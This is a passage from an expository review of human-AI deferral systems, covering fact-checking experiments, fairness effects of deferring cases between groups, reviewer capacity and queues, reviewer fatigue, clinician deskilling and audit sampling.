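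These predictions rest on the strong assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the policy that produced it. The researchers tested this by asking people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, and it had no internet access.

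In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after being shown the model's probability that each was true. People were right 73.5% of the time and the model 73.3%, but not always on the same statements. When the model gave a probability of 50%, which is no better than guessing, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied it. The best policy was therefore to defer to people when the model's probability was between 33% and 69%, and to automate the decision otherwise.

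In the second stage, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Advice on every statement | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Advice with only three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Deferral, model's output hidden | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Deferral, model's output shown | 75.1% | 74.9% |

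For advice on every statement, the prediction is the result of the first stage. All the predictions came within 1.6 points of the actual results. The largest error was for people working alone, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the model are also somewhat easier for people.

Deferral was 2.6 points more accurate than giving people the model's advice on every statement, and 1.6 points more accurate than the model alone. When the model decided the cases where it was confident, showing people its output on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a formula combining each person's stated probability with the model's was 75.3% accurate, so deferral was already nearly as accurate as the two could be together.

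Deferral also saved time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they received advice on every one, and 20 seconds under deferral with the output shown, counting the automated statements as zero.

### Why people under-used the model

The fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting them to weigh the model's probability correctly would have added only 0.1. By contrast, earlier research found that radiologists judged their own skill fairly well but undervalued the AI.

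People also put in less effort when the model was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model gave it a 100% probability of being true than when the model gave it 50%. This reduced the accuracy of their own judgement surprisingly little. The loss was about 2.7 points on statements the model gave a probability below 25%, and close to zero over all statements. A professional who skips an examination because the model is confident might lose more accuracy than someone who skips a web search.

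The physicians may have followed worthless labels because they had almost nothing else to go on, while the fact-checkers may have resisted a useful model because they could look things up and form their own view. The wildlife experiment fits this explanation, since a prediction swayed people more than twice as often when they were unsure. If the explanation is right, automation bias will be worst on the hard cases, which a rule based on the model's confidence tends to defer to people, and under-use will be worst on the easy cases, which the rule automates.

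Knowing the mix can also help people. Suppose a policy automates only the statements that the model rates as probably true and sends the rest to people without showing them the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues' method predicts that people would be right on 65.3% of the remaining statements, compared with 61.2% if their accuracy is treated as fixed, because people who know that more of these statements are false will adjust their answers. They did not test this policy, but the prediction suggests that the galaxy classifiers might have done better had they known what mix to expect.

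### When advice is likely to beat deferral

Giving people advice on every case is at least as accurate as deferral only if, at every probability the model gives, people who see its output are at least as accurate as the model. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would always meet this condition, because they could copy the model whenever they had nothing to add. The accuracy argument for automating some decisions therefore depends on people misusing advice. It would disappear if training or feedback taught them to use advice well, though deferral would still save their time.

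Most experiments suggest that people fall short of this standard. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both where people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI where the AI was more accurate. In the fact-checking results, too, advice raised people's accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, which was still below the model's 73.3%. In most of the pooled experiments, the AI gave people advice, so the average is weak evidence about deferral.

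Pugnana and colleagues' example showed that advice can beat deferral when a single case needs both the human's information and the model's. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the model's is strong enough alone to justify treatment. Suppose 1% of patients have the disease, and treatment makes sense above a 50% chance. A suspicious finding by the doctor multiplies the odds of disease by 20, and so does an alarm from the model. Either one alone raises the chance to about 17%, so neither the doctor nor the model will treat when deciding alone. A doctor who has both can multiply the odds by 400, which raises the chance to about 80%, and will treat.

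The calculation works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the patient has the disease. If the model's alarm only reflects the finding the doctor has already seen, the patient's chance of having the disease is still 17%, and a doctor who counts the finding twice will treat a patient who probably doesn't have it. Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into the value of what the model adds to the doctor's knowledge and the harm from using the advice badly. Advice helps only when the value is larger than the harm.

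As models improve, the case for automation gets stronger unless people also get better at using advice. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web search. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best deferral policy would send 13.9% of them to people and reach 86.7%, while giving people advice on every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These figures assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities exactly as the participants in 2024 responded to GPT-4o's. People who had watched the newer model succeed might trust it more, which would narrow the gap but also make them less likely to catch its remaining errors.

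## How deferral changes fairness between groups

Reviewers may judge some groups more accurately than others, so deferral can change who bears the errors as well as how many there are. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and its software makes 60 errors in each. The lender then defers 100 cases from each group, and the software would have made 25 errors on each set of 100. The analysts make 10 errors on Group 1's cases but 30 on Group 2's, perhaps because they know less about the jobs common in Group 2. Total errors fall to 45 for Group 1 and rise to 65 for Group 2.

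| Cases that go to an analyst | Errors in Group 1 | Errors in Group 2 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 (12%) | 60 (12%) | 120 |
| 100 from each group | 45 (9%) | 65 (13%) | 110 |
| 100 from Group 1 only | 45 (9%) | 60 (12%) | 105 |

Deferring cases from both groups lowers the total errors from 120 to 110, but it opens a gap of four percentage points between the groups' error rates and leaves Group 2 worse off than before. An auditor who checked only the software's decisions would miss this, because the software decides 400 cases from each group and makes 35 errors on each set, an error rate of 8.75%. To find the gap, the auditor has to check all the final decisions, including those made by people.

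Deferring only Group 1's cases leads to fewer errors (105) and a smaller gap (three points). But then nobody in Group 2 gets a human review, however unusual their application.

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

In the lender's example, the gap comes from the analysts. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, show that a gap can open even when the model and the human are both fair. Their example works with four equally common kinds of patient, all of whom have a disease:

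| Kind of patient | Model | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first kind | Finds it | Misses it |
| Group 1, second kind | Misses it | Finds it |
| Group 2, first kind | Finds it | Finds it |
| Group 2, second kind | Misses it | Misses it |

The model and the doctor each find half of the disease cases in each group. In Group 1 they make different mistakes, so the best deferral rule finds every case by giving each patient to whichever of them will find the disease. In Group 2 they make the same mistakes, so the rule still finds only half. With these two deciders, any rule that is right more than half the time overall treats the groups unequally. But Group 2 does no worse than it would with the model or the doctor alone, which makes this gap easier to defend than the lender's.

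Deferral can also equalize error rates between groups when the model and the human are each unfair alone. Suppose a model errs on 10% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2, while a human errs on 20% of Group 1 and 10% of Group 2. If the human decides Group 2's cases and the model decides the rest, the error rate is 10% for both groups. Madras and colleagues similarly argue that if a doctor is biased against one group, a less biased model should defer that group's cases to the doctor less often.

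A deferral rule chosen only for accuracy will be fair between groups only by luck. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) calls fairness both an opportunity and a threat for deferral systems, and notes that several methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's, leave it out.

### Equalized odds for the combined system

Two groups can have the same overall error rate but a different mix of errors. Suppose each group has 500 applicants, of whom 100 would default and 400 would repay, and 60 decisions in each group are wrong. Group 1 might have 20 missed defaults and 40 wrongful refusals, while Group 2 might have 10 missed defaults and 50 wrongful refusals. The false positive rate (the share of repayers who are refused) is then 10% in Group 1 and 12.5% in Group 2, and the false negative rate (the share of defaulters who are approved) is 20% in Group 1 and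 10% in Group 2. Equalized odds is the standard that both rates should be the same in every group.

Madras and colleagues apply this standard to the final decisions of the whole system by adding a penalty to the system loss:

system loss + w × ½ × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates)

In the example, the average gap is ½ × (0.025 + 0.10) = 0.0625. The weight w sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for fairness. If the loss is the error rate and w is 0.2, the designer would give up at most 1.25 percentage points of accuracy to close this gap.

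In bail and lending, selective labels make both rates uncertain, because each is calculated over a total that includes people the court detained or the lender refused, whose outcomes were never observed. If judges detain more of one group, more of that group's outcomes are missing, and the measured gap between groups may be larger or smaller than the real one.

### Tests with biased and inconsistent decision-makers

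Madras and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. The first contains records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica released after investigating COMPAS, a commercial risk score. The task was to predict reoffending, and the groups were Black and non-Black defendants. The second, Heritage Health, contains insurance records. The task was to predict whether a patient had any of the illnesses counted in a standard index of mortality risk, and the groups were patients over and under 70.

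Neither dataset had suitable human decisions, so the researchers trained a second neural network to simulate them. They gave it a fact that the model lacked: whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, or each patient's main medical condition. With this information, the simulated human erred on 24% of defendants and 16% of patients, compared with 29% and 21% for the model.

The researchers then created two worse versions of the decision-maker. They made one biased by reversing the sign of the fairness penalty, so that training rewarded unequal error rates. They made the other inconsistent by flipping 30% of the answers for younger defendants and for male patients, which left it less accurate overall than the model.

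Learning to defer gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than the reject option, which does not account for who receives the case. This was true with both the accurate decision-maker and the biased one. When the decision-maker was biased, learning to defer deferred fewer cases overall and deferred cases from the two groups at different rates, neither of which the reject option could do.

Learning to defer sent the inconsistent decision-maker more cases involving people whom that decision-maker judged reliably, and fewer involving others. The best systems were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. They also did best for the worst-served of four subgroups (by race and age for defendants, and by age and sex for patients), so the improvement did not make results worse for that subgroup.

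These results show that the method can detect and avoid a bias that follows a simple pattern. They are weaker evidence about courts, because no judge knows at a bail hearing whether the defendant will reoffend violently, and real inconsistency is unlikely to stop exactly at the average age. Training also cannot detect a prejudice if the recorded outcomes reflect the same prejudice.

### How abstaining can widen the gap

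Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested how abstaining on low-confidence cases affects a model's accuracy on the rest. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each divided into groups. As the models abstained more, their average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but it rose most for the groups on which they were already more accurate.

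In one task, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In another task, predicting hair colour from photographs of celebrities, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

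The model had learned a misleading shortcut for the groups in these tests. For example, doctors often treat fluid around a lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. A confidence threshold gives little protection, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be confident when it is wrong, and those cases never reach a doctor.

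To analyse the effect, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin. Its size is the model's confidence, on a scale where 0 means a coin toss, and it is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below τ, its accuracy on the remaining cases is

share with margin above τ / (share with margin above τ + share with margin below −τ)

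Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages. With τ at 1, the formula gives:

| Average margin | Accuracy if the model decides everything | Accuracy on the cases it keeps | Share of cases it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% |

Abstaining removes the uncertain cases in the middle. In the third group, more of the confident predictions are wrong than right, so abstaining lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved that for bell curves and many other symmetric curves, raising the threshold always increases accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and decreases it for one that starts below.

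The gap between the first two groups grows from 24.2 points to 27.4, but this compares only the cases the model keeps. If a human is right on 90% of the deferred cases in both groups, final accuracy is 93.0% in the first group and 82.8% in the second, which shrinks the gap to 10.2 points. The second group gains more because more of its cases go to the human. If the human is also worse at judging that group, much of this gain disappears.

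Other evidence also suggests that abstaining does not make predictions fair by itself. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates, found that abstaining reduced errors but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. In one comparison, methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness measures. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that most tests compare only broad groups, although confidence-based abstention affects small subgroups most. A rule could look fair when sex and age are tested separately and still treat older women badly. Small subgroups may be affected most because the model saw few examples of them, which is also why deferral rules defer too often on rare classes.

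### What the remedies cost

A small change in the weight of a fairness penalty can change the deferral policy abruptly. Suppose the lender with two groups minimises its error rate plus w times the gap between the groups' error rates. With no deferral, the total is 0.12. Deferring only Group 1's cases gives 0.105 + 0.03w, and deferring cases from both groups gives 0.11 + 0.04w, which is never the lowest. As w rises past 0.5, the best policy switches from deferring all 100 of Group 1's cases to deferring none, which closes the gap but adds 15 errors. A real system has many kinds of case and would change more gradually, but its designer must still retrain it with different weights to find an acceptable balance.

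Group-specific thresholds avoid retraining. In the simpler system that Madras and colleagues built, each group has its own upper and lower threshold on the model's score. They tried 1,000 random combinations of the four thresholds and kept the best. The drawback, as usual with rules based on scores, is that the system treats everyone in a group with the same score alike.

Charusaie and Samadi's method also works on finished estimates, but it lets the designer set the largest acceptable gap. If the lender sets the limit at two points, it can defer a random two-thirds of Group 1's cases. Group 1 then has 50 errors and Group 2 has 60, for a total of 110, five more than without a limit on the gap. Each one-point reduction in the gap adds five errors. The method uses chance because, when human reviews are limited, finding the best rule without chance is NP-hard, whereas allowing chance in borderline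 cases gives a solution with a simple formula.

The formula scores each option as its chance of being right minus its contribution to the gap, and picks the highest. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal shares of positive predictions in each group, whatever the true outcomes. Suppose the software predicts default more often for Group 2 than for Group 1, and the method sets the adjustment at 0.10. An applicant has a 54% chance of default. An analyst would be right about such applicants 58% of the time and would predict default for half of them.

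| Option | Chance of being right | Score in Group 1 | Score in Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict repayment | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Predict default | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Defer to the analyst | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Under the fairness limit, the software predicts default for an applicant in Group 1 but defers to the analyst on an applicant in Group 2 with an identical file. The analyst would decide both cases if there were no limit. The adjustment for deferral is half as large because the analyst predicts default only half the time.

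Charusaie and Samadi tested their method on the COMPAS data, using predictions from people who had read short descriptions of 1,000 defendants. It reached smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than the penalty method of Madras and colleagues did, but it was not more accurate when the size of the gap did not matter. They also predicted income from US census data, with a simulated expert whose predictions were correct for 85% of white people and 60% of others. On new data, the system stayed within the limits they had set on violations of equalized odds, and accuracy rose as they loosened those limits.

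All three remedies can reduce a gap by making decisions worse for the group that was doing better. When the lender stops deferring Group 1's cases, 15 more people in Group 1 get a wrong decision and nobody in Group 2 gains. Improving decisions for the group doing worse may be better. If analysts with more relevant experience cut the errors on Group 2's deferred cases from 30 to 15, total errors would fall to 95 and the groups' error rates would be 9% and 10%.

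The same reasoning applies to the model. Jones and colleagues retrained their models to minimise the loss in the worst-served group rather than the average loss. The groups then started with similar accuracy, and abstaining raised it at similar rates for all of them. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a separate model for each group of patients and a network that chooses between these models, a clinician, or a combination. On skin images, the system scored 97.2% on a measure that combines accuracy with equality between the sexes, compared with 93.6% for an adapted version of Madras and colleagues' method. However, the simulated clinicians were right 98% of the time for both men and women, so that test contained no human bias to correct.

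### Is human review a benefit to share equally?

A lender could require the same deferral rate in every group. In the two-group example, this means deferring 100 cases from each group, which adds five errors in Group 2. If only errors matter, Group 2 is better off without the analysts, though some of its members may still want a person to hear their case.

Whether human review helps an applicant depends on what the software would otherwise have decided. Review gives a second chance to an applicant the software would have refused, but it brings delay and a risk of refusal to one it would have approved. The federal mortgage scorecard can accept or refer applicants but not refuse them, so a high referral rate puts a group at a disadvantage. Overall deferral rates combine the two situations, so an auditor should count them separately.

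Fair error rates do not guarantee equal access to automated decisions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps each group's error rate below a set limit by abstaining on some cases. Groups whose cases are harder for the model will always get fewer answers, so the paper advises users to monitor how often each group gets one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution cites uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve.

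Some methods defer people whose cases are not especially hard, to balance the statistics between groups. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, consider four measures: the false positive rate, the false negative rate, and the shares of positive and negative predictions that turn out to be right. When groups have different underlying rates of reoffending, an imperfect system cannot equalise all four, except in trivial cases. But if it defers some people, it can equalise all four among the rest.

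Suppose Group 1 has 300 people with a 20% risk and 100 with a 60% risk, while Group 2 has 240 and 160. If the system defers 80 of Group 2's higher-risk people at random, both groups are left with three lower-risk people for each higher-risk one. With calibrated scores, all four measures are then equal across the groups at any cutoff. Deferring 60 lower-risk people from Group 1 and 60 higher-risk people from Group 2 also leaves both groups with the same mix, and it gives them the same deferral rate.

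On the COMPAS data, Canetti and colleagues equalised the four measures by deferring only white defendants, only Black defendants, or equal shares of both. The choice determines who bears the delay and uncertainty of a second process. None of these options guarantees fair final decisions, because judges still decide the deferred cases and their decisions may affect racial groups differently.

### Using group membership in the rule

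Group-specific thresholds and Charusaie and Samadi's adjustment for demographic parity both require knowing a person's group when the decision is made. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex is direct discrimination. US law also forbids lenders to discriminate on these grounds. The two applicants with identical files illustrate the difficulty, because only their group determined who got an analyst.

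A deferral rule can create legal risk even if it ignores group membership. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse systems in which a human makes every decision but sees the model's prediction only when it is certain enough. The uncertainty threshold is the same for everyone, but lenders often have thinner credit records for groups that have suffered discrimination, so more applications from these groups exceed it. These applicants wait longer, and their results depend more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this can be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act. The same argument would apply to a lender that sends only the uncertain cases to a human.

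They consider it legally safer to show the human every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones, though they are unsure whether this improves decisions. The wildlife experiment in the previous section gives some reason to doubt that it does, because seeing the model's predictions made people less accurate.

Using group membership also has a statistical justification. Canetti and colleagues show that even when a score is calibrated within every group, turning it into a yes-or-no decision loses different information for each group. A single threshold therefore cannot, in general, make positive predictions equally reliable across groups.

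One compromise is to use group membership in training but not in decisions, as Jones and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues do. The institution must still collect this information for training, and the rule may learn to infer a person's group. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, the network that assigned skin images to models did not receive the patient's sex, but when it chose a sex-specific model, it chose the one matching the patient's sex about 70% of the time.

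A rule that defers cases from one group more often also creates a privacy problem, which Soen and colleagues raise for loans. Anyone who learns that an application went to manual review can better guess the applicant's group, even if the application doesn't include it.

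## Running a deferral system: reviewer time, change and audits

The optimal rule defers every case in which the human has the lower expected loss, but reviewers can take only a limited number of cases a day. When the rule defers more cases than they can take, the system has to rank cases by how much a review would help.

### Ranking cases when reviews are scarce

Suppose a lender's analysts can review 100 files a day. Of the day's 1,000 files, 250 would benefit from a review:

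| Kind of file | Files | Software's error rate | Analysts' error rate | Errors avoided per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 60 | 25% | 10% | 15 |
| New job | 90 | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| Short credit history | 100 | 35% | 31% | 4 |

With enough analysts, the lender would defer all 250 files and avoid about 20 errors. If its analysts can review only 100, it should start at the top of the table and defer all 60 self-employed applicants and 40 of those with new jobs, which avoids 9 + 3.2 = 12.2 errors. If it instead deferred the 100 files with the lowest confidence, the analysts would spend the whole day on short credit histories and avoid only four errors.

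The ranking also shows how many errors extra capacity would avoid. One more review would go to an applicant with a new job and avoid 0.08 errors. When some reviews take longer than others, the lender should rank files by errors avoided per minute. If a self-employed file takes 30 minutes and a new-job file takes 10, an hour spent on self-employed files avoids 0.3 errors and an hour on new-job files avoids 0.48, so the lender should review the new-job files first.

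An institution can also give a machine's errors extra weight in the ranking, for instance because they are harder to notice and correct. The extra weight may matter less than expected. Raghu and colleagues found their model made no errors on about 40% of the retina photographs, so a clinic could automate those regardless of the weight.

### When deferred cases have to wait

The lender can rank the day's files this way only if it has all of them at once. When cases arrive one at a time, the system must decide on each before later ones arrive, and every deferred case may delay those that follow.

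Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. The system should defer when

expected cost of the model's error > cost of a review + cost of the extra waiting

The extra waiting depends on the backlog. It is easiest to calculate at the end of a session, when no more questions will arrive. In their experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each round of waiting costs 0.03. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. A question that joins b others therefore waits (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds on average, and deferring it costs

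0.25 + 0.03 × [(b + 1)/0.35 − 1]

| Questions already waiting | Cost of deferring one more | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

If the model has a 60% chance of being right, the system should defer when the queue is empty but not when four questions are waiting. Earlier in the session, deferring a question adds more delay than the table shows, because questions deferred later will also have to wait behind it.

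Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. If the experts sometimes err, the left-hand side of the rule should be the model's expected error cost minus theirs.

The system must also estimate the model's accuracy, but it gets the correct answer only for questions it defers. If its first estimate is too high, it stops deferring and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. The researchers' algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate until it has enough reviews.

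This caution matters most when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. The researchers measured confidence by asking each question 20 times and counting how often the answers agreed. On medical exam questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%. A simple rule that treated the confidence as accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best version of the learning algorithm. The rule was competitive on two sets of mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative.

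### Sharing cases among several reviewers

Reviewers differ in their skills and working hours, so a system may also have to choose who gets each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called DeCCaF. It needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case, which is what most institutions have.

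DeCCaF first trains an ordinary classifier, then a second model that uses the details of a case and the identity of a reviewer to estimate the chance that this reviewer would be right. Because the second model is trained on the whole team's decisions, it can learn both which cases are hard and how reviewers differ. Both models weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong, since some errors are worse than others.

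Finally, a solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once. It looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of correct decisions that keeps within each reviewer's limit. Suppose two analysts can take one file each:

| | File 1 | File 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A's chance of being right | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst B's chance of being right | 90% | 60% |

A system that handled the files in order would give file 1 to A, the better analyst, and leave file 2 to B. The expected number of correct decisions would be 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Giving file 1 to B and file 2 to A would raise it to 1.80.

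Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these alerts among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. About 2,900 past decisions per analyst were available for training. In the main tests, wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost 5.7% as much as missing a fraud. The table shows the cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1:

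| Who decided the alerts | 5% of honest applicants flagged | 15% of honest applicants flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all rejected) | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Classifier and analysts, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Classifier and analysts, one-versus-all | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Classifier and analysts, DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

The one-versus-all method trained a separate model for each analyst and sent a case to the next-best analyst when the best one had no capacity left. DeCCaF's costs were 6% and 10% lower. DeCCaF was significantly better than one-versus-all in five of six combinations of alert rate and error cost. In the sixth, where a false alarm cost about 1% as much as a missed fraud, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, and its estimates of which decisions the analysts would get right were worse than guessing.

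The classifier had to handle about a tenth of the alerts, and so did each analyst, so the experiment shows how to divide a fixed workload but not how much of it people should do. The analysts were simulated, and they never got tired or improved.

Staffing also affects how an institution should train its model. Alves and colleagues advise against training the model to specialise in the cases it will keep, because it may have to decide the others when reviewers are away. For example, the lender's formula fitted to salaried applicants worked best alongside the analyst, but when used alone it did much worse than the compromise formula.

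### Tired reviewers

A deferral rule reflects the mistakes of the model version it was built for, so updating the model can make the rule worse, as can a recession or a new mix of applicants. After an update, reviewers may also get a different mix of cases, which can change their accuracy.

Reviewers' performance can change within a single morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks such changes using the order of the cases and whether the reviewer was right on the last deferred case with a known answer.

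One test used simulated reviewers that followed the accuracy patterns of three people who had labelled images. Replacing a rule that ignored time with the new system raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The new system also did better than that rule on chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated reviewers.

Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the session. A version given only each case's position in the session did about as well, and withholding all feedback about the reviewer reduced performance by at most 0.4 percentage points. Feedback helped slightly more, by up to 0.6 points, when a reviewer had an unexpected slump. A hospital whose doctors tire at predictable times might therefore get most of the benefit from a timetable.

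A system that has stopped deferring to a tired reviewer gets no new decisions from that reviewer to show when they have recovered. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, deal with a similar problem by choosing the decider at random in a small share of cases. This produces some worse decisions now but keeps the information about every decider up to date.

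### Can working with AI make doctors worse?

A slower change is the loss of skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, but they switched it on only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

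Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to such help become less focused without it.

Other explanations are possible. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra colonoscopies mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from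 their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss of skill in a Norwegian trial of 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. For the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates in the first and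 last phases were about the same.

The two results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using the software, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But their trial counted growths by size without laboratory confirmation, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

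*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Both colonoscopy studies concern AI advice, and deferral could affect skills differently because reviewers stop seeing the kinds of case that the model decides. They might get out of practice on those cases, and nobody would notice until the model failed.

The Polish data also show why an institution should measure its reviewers before it introduces a model. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with the software and 22.4% without it. An institution with only the later figures could conclude that the software helped, without seeing that both rates were lower than before.

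### Auditing a random sample

A running deferral system can easily store the model's answers on deferred cases, but its records don't show how a human would have decided the cases the model kept. An institution can find out by also sending a small random share of those cases to a reviewer. The reviewer should not see the model's answer or know which cases are part of the audit.

The sample has to be random because checking only low-confidence cases would miss confident mistakes. A random sample also gives reviewers some practice on ordinary cases. Alves and colleagues propose random assignment to be fair to staff, since the best analyst's error rate may look worse than a colleague's if they always get the hardest cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* warns that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommends using them only for deferral decisions.

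The auditor can use the sample to compare the accuracy of the model and the reviewers, separately for kept and deferred cases. The model should be more accurate on kept cases, and the reviewers should be more accurate on deferred ones. The auditor should also use the final decisions to calculate false positive and false negative rates for each group of people.

The auditor should test calibration separately. If the model had about 90% confidence in 200 of the audited cases, it should be right on about 180 of them. A well-calibrated model would get fewer than 172 right only about 3% of the time. The auditor should run the same test on the system's estimates of the reviewers' accuracy, because the deferral rule depends on both.

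All this requires knowing the correct answers. A clinic can ask a panel to settle the scans on which the model and the doctor disagree, plus a few on which they agree, to catch shared mistakes. A lender has to wait to see which borrowers default, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In the meantime, it can watch for a rise in disagreements between its software and its analysts.

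### How many cases to read twice

Suppose a clinic's model decides 750 scans a week and was wrong on 4% of them when the clinic tested it. The clinic wants an 80% chance of noticing if the error rate rises, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one, the number of scans that a doctor must also read is about

[(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

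where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%.

| Error rate rises from 4% to | Scans to read twice | Time needed if doctors reread 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,558 | 68 weeks |
| 6% | 682 | 18 weeks |
| 8% | 190 | 5 weeks |

A small audit can catch a doubling of the error rate fairly quickly but takes over a year to catch a rise of one percentage point. These figures are for a clinic that knows its old error rate exactly. If it had to estimate the old and new rates from samples of equal size, it would need about 1,470 scans in each period to detect a rise from 4% to 6%.

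Small groups are harder to protect. Detecting the same rise in a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take about 180 weeks. The clinic could bring that back to 18 weeks by rereading half of the group's scans, which would add about 34 readings a week. It would then have to give those scans less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

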